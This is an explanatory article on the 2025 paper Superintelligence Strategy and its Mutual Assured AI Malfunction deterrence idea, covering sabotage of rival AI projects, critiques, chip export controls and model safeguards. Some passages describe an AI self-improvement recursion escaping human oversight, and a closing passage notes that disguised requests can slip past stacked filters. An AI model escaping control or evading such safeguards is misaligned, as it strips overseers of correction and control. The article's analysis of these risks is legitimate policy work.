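# Superintelligence Strategy and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

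## The paper and its case against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is a policy paper on how states should deal with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its central claim is that a state racing alone to build such an AI should expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and they think governments can turn it into a stable form of deterrence. They also recommend nonproliferation, which here means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. The paper also argues against a proposal, then gaining support in Washington, that the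 United States set up a new Manhattan Project, like the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, to reach superintelligence first.

Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and directed it when the paper came out. Schmidt was chief executive of Google until 2011 and later chaired a commission that advised Congress on AI and national security. Wang ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer and head of its Superintelligence Labs, as Lichtenberg reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026). Wang, who warned in the paper against a race to superintelligence, now heads the AI work at one of the companies trying to build it. He was still worried in November 2026, when he wrote that models would clearly become able to automate all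 of AI research, and that it was hard to see humanity keeping control if such self-improvement ran without constraint.

The authors released a short standard version and a longer expert version, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* recommended to policy professionals. They posted the expert version as a preprint on 7 March 2025 and revised it on 14 April. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* also mentions an op-ed in *Time* for a general audience. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the nonprofit's advocacy arm, urged policymakers in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* to carry out the strategy.

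Deterrence discourages an act by shaping what the actor expects to result from it. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act, such as bombing an invader's cities. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as a well-defended border does. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) works by punishment. Each nuclear power keeps enough weapons out of reach, in submarines for instance, to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither side gains by striking first. MAIM adapts MAD's name and some of its logic but relies on denial, since the racing state mainly stands to lose the project itself. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that MAD rests on retaliation, while MAIM rests on preemption.

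### The threats and the intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues start from three dangers. A rival state could use superintelligence to gain a strategic monopoly, meaning power that even nuclear-armed opponents could not resist. Terrorists could use AI skilled in hacking or virology to cause a catastrophe that was previously beyond their ability. And humans could lose the ability to correct or stop an AI, which would endanger every country, including the one that built it.

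The monopoly is the least obvious of these, because a country with nuclear weapons is very hard to dominate. The authors' answer is "superweapons", new technologies that would undo nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja mention advanced missile defence, next-generation drones and comprehensively destructive cyberweapons, but they put less weight on any particular weapon than on the advantage of being able to invent and field new ones faster than any other state. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post that accompanied the paper's release, Hendrycks conceded that a monopoly would probably require undermining MAD and called that "a high bar".

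A state is supposed to reach superintelligence through an intelligence recursion, in which AIs carry out all AI research and each generation designs the next. At present, AIs only assist human researchers. Superintelligence Strategy gives the example of a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. On a naive count, that is the labour of a million researchers working around the clock. Progress would not speed up a millionfold, because research also requires experiments, which need chips and take time. But the paper argues that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI progress into a year, and that if each round of improvement made the next one faster, the process could escape human oversight altogether.

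The paper therefore treats the recursion as the most likely route to both dominance and loss of control. Humans could lose control because they would be handing over the design of new systems when they had the least time to check them.

### What the paper rejects

Hendrycks and colleagues consider three existing strategies and turn all of them down.

- **No restrictions.** Some people want no testing requirements for AI companies, no export controls on AI chips and continued open release of American model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI. They argue that controls would concentrate power, and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. The paper dismisses this as neither credible nor coherent from a national security perspective, since it would put weaponizable AI in the hands of rivals and terrorists alike.
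- **A voluntary moratorium.** Others want developers to halt, either now or once an AI shows some hazardous ability such as hacking. The authors object that hazardous abilities are exactly what militaries want. Without a way to verify a halt, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on.
- **A monopoly.** One project gets to superintelligence first and stays ahead for good. A gentler variant would place the project under an international consortium, on the model of the physics laboratory CERN, but the authors note that policymakers have shown less interest in it. The version they worry about is the American Manhattan Project.

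The paper's objection to a moratorium applies only to a voluntary one that nobody can check or enforce. The paper later recommends inspections and other verification.

### The case for a national project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a Manhattan Project for AI the first of its recommendations for the year. It said Congress should fund a program to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive domain. It also wanted the government to have authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and datacenter companies, and the Pentagon to give AI the highest priority when allocating scarce goods. The commission reasoned that China was racing too, and that whichever country got there first would gain an advantage the other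 could not easily reverse.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, had made a longer case that June in an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he recalled how the physicist Leo Szilard was mocked for his early alarm about an atomic bomb until experiments persuaded most of his colleagues and the government stepped in. Aschenbrenner expected AI to follow the same course, with scientists, executives and officials reaching a consensus as superintelligence came into view, and a government project after that. He also supported such a project, because he thought that a startup could not protect its model weights from Chinese intelligence and that something as powerful as superintelligence belonged under a proper chain of command.

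His best argument is about safety. When an AI starts behaving strangely, only a country that is far ahead can stop for some months without being overtaken. If that is right, a large American lead reduces the danger of losing control, and a national project with tight security is the way to get that lead.

### The case against it

The paper's first objection is that the site would be exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues picture the government using its emergency powers over industry to channel AI chips into a compound in the desert. Satellites would spot the compound easily, and an attacker could reach it. Burying or otherwise protecting a datacenter of that size is slow and extremely expensive. A project that depends on tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, and the power and cooling to run them, could not hide its purpose for years as the original Manhattan Project did.

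The project would also be hard to staff securely, because a large fraction of the top researchers it would need are Chinese nationals. Hendrycks adds in his post that many researchers at American labs have family in rival countries, and that many others would fail to get a security clearance. The project could exclude these people and progress more slowly, or hire them and accept a higher risk of leaks and sabotage. During the original Manhattan Project, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. This helped the Soviets catch up but did not stop the American bomb.

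Superintelligence Strategy centers its argument on China's position. If the American project works, China will face a rival that can dictate terms, and if Washington loses control of the result, China will face the same catastrophe as everyone else. Its survival is at stake in both cases, so it has reason to interfere early, whichever is more likely. The paper criticizes advocates of a Manhattan Project for assuming that rivals will accept being dominated or killed.

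The paper's argument seems right about China's interests but less reliable as a prediction of what China would do. It assumes that Chinese leaders believe in superintelligence firmly enough to risk a war over it. It also applies to private projects, because if Chinese leaders fear an American superintelligence, they should fear one built by a company nearly as much as one built by the government. A Manhattan Project would add a declared intention and a single place to attack.

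The last objection is that a race can push the people running it to accept extreme risks. In 1942 some of the physicists working on the bomb worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led part of the work, later recalled deciding that the project should stop if the odds were worse than about three in a million. Today, prominent people in AI put the odds of catastrophe from an AI beyond human control at 10 percent or more, which is more than thirty thousand times Compton's limit. Superintelligence Strategy argues that people would go ahead at such odds because of competition, since a leader who expects defeat as the alternative will accept a gamble that would otherwise look insane. The AI figures are personal judgements, however, because nobody can calculate the risk as Compton's colleagues could for the atmosphere.

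Superintelligence Strategy and Aschenbrenner both hold that a close race is dangerous, but they directly disagree about how America should respond. Aschenbrenner concludes that it should open up a large lead, while Hendrycks doubts that it can. In an interview for Lawfare, Hendrycks said that a strategy of racing ahead no longer looked robust, because neither country could assume a substantial lead over the other.

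#### The outcome tree

The authors set out the possibilities in a decision tree that starts with Washington launching the project.

- China sabotages the project, and the two countries escalate against each other.
- China does not sabotage it, and pulls ahead anyway. If China loses control of its own recursion, the result is "omnicide", the death of everyone. If it keeps control and builds a superweapon, it crushes the United States. If it keeps control but gets no superweapon, the two escalate.
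- China does not sabotage it, and the United States pulls ahead. The same three endings follow with the roles reversed, so that this time a superweapon crushes China.

In the scenario that "Superintelligence Strategy" describes more fully, the American project escapes sabotage, outpaces China and keeps its recursion under control, but produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. Although the balance of power barely changes, China treats the attempt as a severe escalation because it was a bid for monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues regard extreme escalation as the typical outcome of such a project and omnicide as the worst.

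The tree gives no probabilities, so "typical" is the authors' judgement. For the United States to win outright, China must hold back, the American project must get ahead, the recursion must stay under control and a superweapon must come out of it. If each step had a 70% chance, given the ones before, the chance of all four would be about 24%. A supporter of the project could choose higher probabilities. The supporter could also object that the tree should be compared with one in which Washington decides *not* to launch and China may go ahead alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* answers that American sabotage would deter China in the same way. Its case against the Manhattan Project therefore partly depends on its case for MAIM, because holding back looks much safer if the deterrent works.

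### Does a lead become dominance?

All of this assumes that the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney give three reasons to doubt it. First, AI advanced at a manageable pace between 2022 and 2025, with China only about six months behind the United States, and this may continue. Second, China could probably steal the weights of a leading American model, which would keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. Third, nuclear powers could probably protect their arsenals well enough to strike back, whatever AI their enemy had.

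Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead in months is a poor measure of the gap in capability once a recursion starts. If research goes ten times faster, the paper's own figure, a country that begins its recursion six months before its rival will have made five years' worth of progress at the old pace by the time the rival begins. A commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's essay makes the same point and offers a clever answer on theft. The commenter argues that the gap in capability is what threatens a state, so stealing a rival's weights is itself a way to blunt the rival's bid. The Fuchs case fits this description fairly well.

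I don't think the reply answers the third objection, about nuclear forces, and a sceptic could fairly press it. For a country to gain dominance, its lead in time must first become a lead in capability, and the recursion might do that. The country must then turn that capability into weapons that can find and destroy another country's submarines and missiles, or intercept all its missiles in flight. That takes factories, tests and deployment as well as ideas, and Hendrycks and Khoja say only that a state with superintelligence "might" manage it.

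Evidence from late 2026 bears on how much capability a given amount of time brings. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies normally keep private. They give the loss of each OpenAI model after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text, and lower is better. Pachocki accepted that competitors would learn from the figures, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted a trend to the 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, six months bring about as much improvement as three and a half years did before.

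Such a jump would turn a small gap in time into a large gap in capability, but it may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Fixing the problem could have delivered the gains from two years of ordinary human research at once, without any recursive self-improvement. Loss is also an incomplete measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The omission can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The curves that OpenAI and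 Anthropic have published show that progress can speed up abruptly, but they cover only the two companies' own models, so they don't show whether China would fall behind when it did.

Forecasters still disagree about the recursion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil was on the sceptical side of the debate, yet a defence ministry would not ignore a 20% chance of this within little more than two years. The recursion looks more plausible now than it did in March 2025, but the reasoning that better AI would lead to the defeat of a nuclear power is much the same. The plausibility of the recursion may be enough for the argument against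 a Manhattan Project, since rivals could act on the fear of dominance without proof that it would follow.

### What Washington has done since

The United States has not launched the project that the commission asked for. The closest equivalent in name is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 and assigned to the Energy Department, the successor to the agency that took over the original Manhattan Project. The order compares the mission to that project in urgency and ambition, but the mission's purpose is to combine the department's supercomputers and the government's scientific data into a platform for training scientific AI models and automating research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. Private companies are partners in the mission and still build their own frontier models.

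The White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, leaves that division of labour in place. Its full name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, can mislead, because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, as Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explain in *What's In A Name?*. Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The government now acts as supervisor, and the race that Hendrycks and colleagues feared a single desert compound would provoke is taking place in the companies' own datacenters.

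## How deterrence by sabotage is meant to work

A rival would attack the datacenters that American companies now use in this race, and MAIM depends on those datacenters staying easy to attack. Any state facing a rival's project has the motive already described for China, since its survival is at stake whether the project succeeds or escapes control. It also has the means, because large datacenters are hard to hide or bury. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI labs is lax, and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years.

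If both governments know all this, a government considering a bid for monopoly should expect its project to be sabotaged before it succeeds, and so should not start. In its simplest form, this deterrence works without a treaty, although Hendrycks and Khoja think the more stable forms would include verification and enforcement.

Deterrence requires all of these steps. A state that fears a rival's project must also be able to damage it, and the rival must believe the threat. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments will be sure enough of the danger to act on it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals' technology, and prepare to disrupt it, even when much less is at stake. That is a good reason to expect states to have the tools ready, but a head of government would still have to order their use.

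### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues call any act that disables or degrades a rival's AI project a maiming attack. They arrange a state's options as an escalation ladder, an ordered list of responses from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building and how far along it is.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly make the AI's training go badly.
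3. Overt cyberattacks, which disrupt the project in ways the victim is bound to notice.
4. Physical strikes on datacenters, which the authors think are probably unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

An escalation ladder gives the rival a chance to back down while the damage is still small. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that it also suits an attacker who isn't sure the milder methods work and wants to try them first. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

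Abecassis also notes that the top rung, threatening a rival's other assets, is deterrence by punishment, while the lower rungs, sabotage and strikes on datacenters, are deterrence by denial. Strategists generally regard denial as more stable and less likely to escalate, so it matters whether the lower rungs are enough to deter a rival. If they aren't, MAIM has to rely partly on punishment, which *Superintelligence Strategy* says it does without.

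### Why the authors think protection fails

A state determined to win the race would surely try to harden its AI project against spying and attack, most obviously by building underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this takes three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raises the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, much of which the state could otherwise spend on chips. A rival could also interfere during the extra years of construction, and some of the employees might be working for the rival even after the bunker was finished.

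A state could instead protect its project without physically hardening its facilities, by threatening all-out retaliation for any maiming attack. Khoja, who works with Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety, calls this "effective hardening" in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, and considers it a plausible but destabilizing way out of MAIM.

Dispersal is a more serious problem for the case made in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers may learn to train AI across many sites, which would leave an attacker with no single building to aim at. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the research institute RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Khoja is considering a world of "few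 frontier datacenters" with terrible security, and accepts that states will have to deal with the problem once that world has gone.

The number of targets depends on what the attacker wants to stop. A single enormous training run still needs many chips working closely together, and only a few places can host one. An intelligence recursion may be easier to spread out. The 10,000 copies of an AI researcher in the paper's example could work in separate buildings, although the models they design would still need large training runs. An attacker might therefore delay the next model while copies of the current one continued their research.

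### Keeping the standoff stable

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends several measures to prevent mistaken or excessive attacks. It proposes that rival powers agree on the steps of escalation, so that neither side mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. It recommends building large datacenters in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack on them would not endanger cities. It also proposes inspections to let states distinguish a destabilizing project from a datacenter that only serves consumers. AIs could carry out some of these inspections by examining code on site and reporting only whether the facility was following the rules, with less risk of leaking secrets than human inspectors would pose. Off-switches under joint control would let states halt a project without attacking it.

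Rivals don't usually let inspectors into their most sensitive sites, but *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to insist. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat carries weight only if a state can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it needs inspections to tell. Good enough espionage could provide that information without inspections, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with espionage and add verification later.

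One counterintuitive recommendation is that states should not harden their AI projects against attack. The reasoning is that a state that buries its datacenters looks as if it is preparing a bid for monopoly, and its rivals may attack before construction is finished. Khoja suggests that a state could threaten to cripple any project that tried to build a large underground datacenter. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement to stay exposed during the Cold War. They signed a treaty in 1972 limiting their missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

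Researchers at RAND recommend nearly the opposite. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, and to exchange formal promises with China not to attack each other's projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the American AI industry more resilient, so that the country can get through the transition however it unfolds. The advice on hardening differs mostly because of a disagreement about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would make a well-protected rival tolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues think a recursion could produce a sudden leap, which would make a project that nobody can attack the most frightening kind.

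The standoff is meant to be temporary and to leave room for superintelligence later. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for "some years", until states can move to arrangements they can verify. After that, *Superintelligence Strategy* envisages a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and a negotiated sharing of the benefits. MAIM is meant to prevent one state from running a recursion alone and in a hurry.

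### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

| What made MAD work | Wildeford and Delaney's verdict on MAIM |
|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable red line | Missing: AI advances gradually |
| Each side can see an attack coming | Missing: states may hide projects or misjudge them |
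| The victim knows who attacked | Missing: AI could imitate another country's methods |
| The means to retaliate survive a first strike | Unclear |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Unclear: developers can rebuild datacenters or move training |
| Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves | Unclear: an advanced AI might escape control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Missing so far |

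Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test. Because MAIM works by preemption, a state disables a project without waiting to be attacked, so it doesn't need weapons that would survive a first strike. MAIM doesn't require attribution either, since a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back whoever the saboteur is. Khoja's comment adds that MAIM means only that each side can sabotage the other's development projects, whereas two of the objections seem to treat it as a contest in which AIs attack each other.

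This reply works for attribution and for surviving a first strike, but it doesn't address whether the attack succeeds. A maiming attack has to stop an activity that the victim can restart, for example from a backup, whereas a nuclear warhead that gets through destroys a city, which can't be restored that way.

Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD. The Cold War didn't turn into open war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires states to be ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja wouldn't dispute the contrast, since they call the nuclear parallel a teaching device and prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is closer but not very reassuring. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges but only slowed the programme,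 and in June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites.

### Description or advice?

Wildeford and Delaney complain that they can't tell whether the paper predicts how states will behave or recommends it. The answers to this have differed. In question 6 of its FAQ, Superintelligence Strategy says that it doesn't advocate first strikes on AI facilities. It says it describes a form of deterrence, in which the threat of a response discourages reckless projects, and it favors more communication between rivals so that nobody has to carry out the threat.

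Hendrycks and Schmidt sounded more like advocates in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time essay published the week the paper came out. They predicted that MAIM would become the default, but also wrote that the United States "must make clear" that a rival's destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation". They called for more cyberattack capability and closer surveillance of foreign AI programmes. The word "retaliation" is also hard to reconcile with the later argument that MAIM doesn't depend on it.

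Khoja concedes that the paper could have been clearer and separates two claims. The descriptive claim is that large AI projects are currently easy to spy on and cripple, and that states have strong reasons to do both. The normative claim is that states should keep AI projects vulnerable in this way as the technology changes, for instance by centralizing their computing power even when they no longer need to.

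This is the most defensible version, though it weakens the claim that MAIM is the default. If the standoff lasts only as long as states choose to leave their most valuable projects exposed, it is a policy they could abandon. MAIM also looks premature as a description of how governments think. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why nobody could yet see threats or sabotage aimed at AI progress, apart from export controls. Mazarr, writing in 2026, finds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts see a gradual competition and no approaching moment of defeat. Covert sabotage could be happening without outsiders knowing. But a secret threat can't deter, so the lack of public threats counts against the claim that deterrence is already working.

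### Does sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

Denial deters only if the project is very likely to fail, but Abecassis argues that the available methods mostly cause delay. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference early, and they can restore a copy saved before the damage. Attackers would also struggle to reach enough of the hardware. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have, and AI chips sit in many places under different operators, who can cut the power once they spot an attack. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis has watched, players acting as the American and Chinese governments commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects without halting either. Abecassis admits that this is a limited sample, and the results depend on what the organizers assume sabotage can do.

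Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, raise a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state loses its program whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is sabotaged. Since it loses about as much either way, it may as well defy the threat.

Some invented numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the state that gets it first, the project costs 10, and holding back is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, the expected return from racing is

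100 × (1 − *p*) − 10.

Racing returns −5 if sabotage succeeds 95% of the time and +40 if it succeeds half the time. The break-even point is 90%, so a sensible state races only when sabotage succeeds less often than that.

If sabotage works half the time, the rival must add a punishment to deter the state. A state that reached superintelligence could presumably no longer be punished, so the punishment falls only in the half of cases where sabotage works. It must therefore exceed 80, eight times the cost of the project, to cancel an expected gain of 40. It is hard to imagine a punishment that large short of war.

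RAND's objection corresponds to the small gap between the payoff for holding back, 0, and the payoff for being sabotaged, −10. The gap disappears once the state has spent the 10, because it has then lost that amount whether it stops or is sabotaged.

Two changes to the numbers weaken deterrence. If the prize is worth 1,000, sabotage has to succeed more than 99% of the time, and the paper describes the prize as close to unlimited. A state that expects its rival to race might also value holding back at −20 instead of 0. It would then race even against 95% sabotage, because the expected value of racing, −5, is the smaller loss. Denial may therefore restrain neither side unless it restrains both at once. However, the example leaves out how cautious governments can be. Abecassis accepts that leaders might turn down a gamble with a positive expected return if it would probably end in the public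 failure of a huge investment.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state that insists on racing. That state can learn from early, mild interventions how seriously its rivals take the matter. If the threats apply specifically to a recursion, they may push it toward less dangerous methods. It will also have to divert money from research to hardening. If it races on regardless, the other states will at least know what they are dealing with and can consider "sober next steps". These are real benefits, but most of them come from slowing a rival down and learning about its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja still believe that no state would race at all costs against such a response, but they would need to establish this for the word "deterrence" to fit.

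The value of a delay depends on how far ahead the leader is. Sabotage that delays the leader by six months erases a six-month lead, which could decide the outcome during a recursion. If both sides sabotage each other and each loses six months, as roughly happened in the exercises, the gap stays the same.

### The strikes on datacenters in the Gulf

The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel provided some evidence that real datacenters are as exposed as the MAIM argument assumes. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, this was the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure and was very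 probably deliberate. AGSI, an institute that studies the Gulf states, points out that such sites have spare power and connections, but that their physical security is mainly meant to keep out intruders. Cloud companies normally cope with the loss of a site by shifting work to others nearby, but this failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once (Christian 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*).

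Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that six months after the strikes, AWS's Bahrain region was still offline and the company had given up on restoring data that existed only in one of its three UAE zones. Yet most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. This supports Abecassis on software, since a developer with a copy of its model elsewhere would not lose the model. It also supports Hendrycks and Khoja on hardware, because the computing capacity has been offline for longer than the lead that either superpower is likely to have.

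Iran was already at war and hit ordinary cloud facilities close to home, whereas China would have to reach sites deep inside the United States to strike a frontier AI project. But a developer that lost one of the few sites able to train its largest models would find it much harder to get equivalent space than AWS customers, who had a worldwide network to move to.

The Gulf states have kept building datacenters despite the attacks. Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened OpenAI's planned datacenter in Abu Dhabi by name, but state-backed firms kept working on the five-gigawatt campus there, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. OpenAI had not signed a lease by September, more than a year after its plans became public, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The UAE is now considering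 putting datacenters underground, the response that *Superintelligence Strategy* most seeks to discourage.

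## Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and staying competitive

The threat of sabotage restrains only actors with an AI project to lose. Terrorist groups usually have no large datacenter and are harder to predict than governments, so Hendrycks and colleagues add a second pillar, nonproliferation. It limits the capabilities of "rogue actors", the paper's term for terrorist groups and small pariah states, whereas MAIM is meant to restrain the intent of great powers. The third pillar is competitiveness, because a state can survive these threats and still fall behind.

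In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000 despite its limited expertise. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a similar group with AI help could make a pathogen, which, unlike sarin, spreads by itself. They also think that attackers have the advantage, because cures take longer to develop than pathogens, and power grids and water systems often run on old software that operators can't update without interrupting service. If they are right, attackers would keep that advantage even if everyone had the same AI.

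### Tracking the chips

The first part of nonproliferation is compute security, which means treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues propose requiring sellers to get a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Inspectors would compare the chips on site with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. Officials would also verify the disposal of obsolete chips to prevent anyone from secretly reselling them.

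The chips could help by reporting their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away. The reply must carry a cryptographic signature that only that chip can produce, so that another device can't answer for it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect several such measurements to locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to identify the country. A chip in the wrong country could then lock itself. They think firmware updates could add much of this to existing chips, and expect these measures to reduce smuggling but not end it.

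One weakness of the comparison with uranium is that every bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas a model needs a huge number of chips only during training and far fewer to run. Compute security could stop a terrorist group from training a frontier model, which such a group was never likely to try, but it would do much less to stop the group from running someone else's. Compute security is more useful against states, and the US government uses it against them.

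American policy has loosened since the paper came out. In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences for certain advanced chips bound for China. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department moved to case-by-case review, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nash reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026) that the administration has since approved very large sales to Chinese companies while restricting seven Asian firms.

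Chips also reach China illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with the controls (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues had given the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China. The US government now suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia, of helping China obtain restricted chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests measuring compute security by the number of high-end chips whose location is unknown. By that measure, smuggling is a failure of nonproliferation, whereas a licensed sale mainly reduces the United States' lead.

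Congress is considering at least four bills, which Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track where the chips are.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of advanced chipmaking equipment destined for China.
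- The Remote Access Security Act would help the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in overseas datacenters.

The Chip Security Act is closest to the paper's proposal, with options that include inspections, company attestations and location pings. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's people told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The blogger Laiba Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the version a House committee passed in March calls the inspections "periodic",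 and that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare. Nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits for this reason.

Even a perfect location check reveals only where a chip is, and the user may be in another country. The remote access bill is meant to close that gap. All these measures were still pending on 3 December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple would pass as high as 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

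### Safeguards on the models

AI security covers the models that companies offer to the public. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and filter what users ask and what the model answers. They can also add "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model when its internal activity suggests it is working on weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose customer checks, so that a verified virologist could get help that an anonymous account could not.

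No single layer has to be perfect. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets through. Real layers are less independent, since a disguise that gets past one filter may well get past the next.

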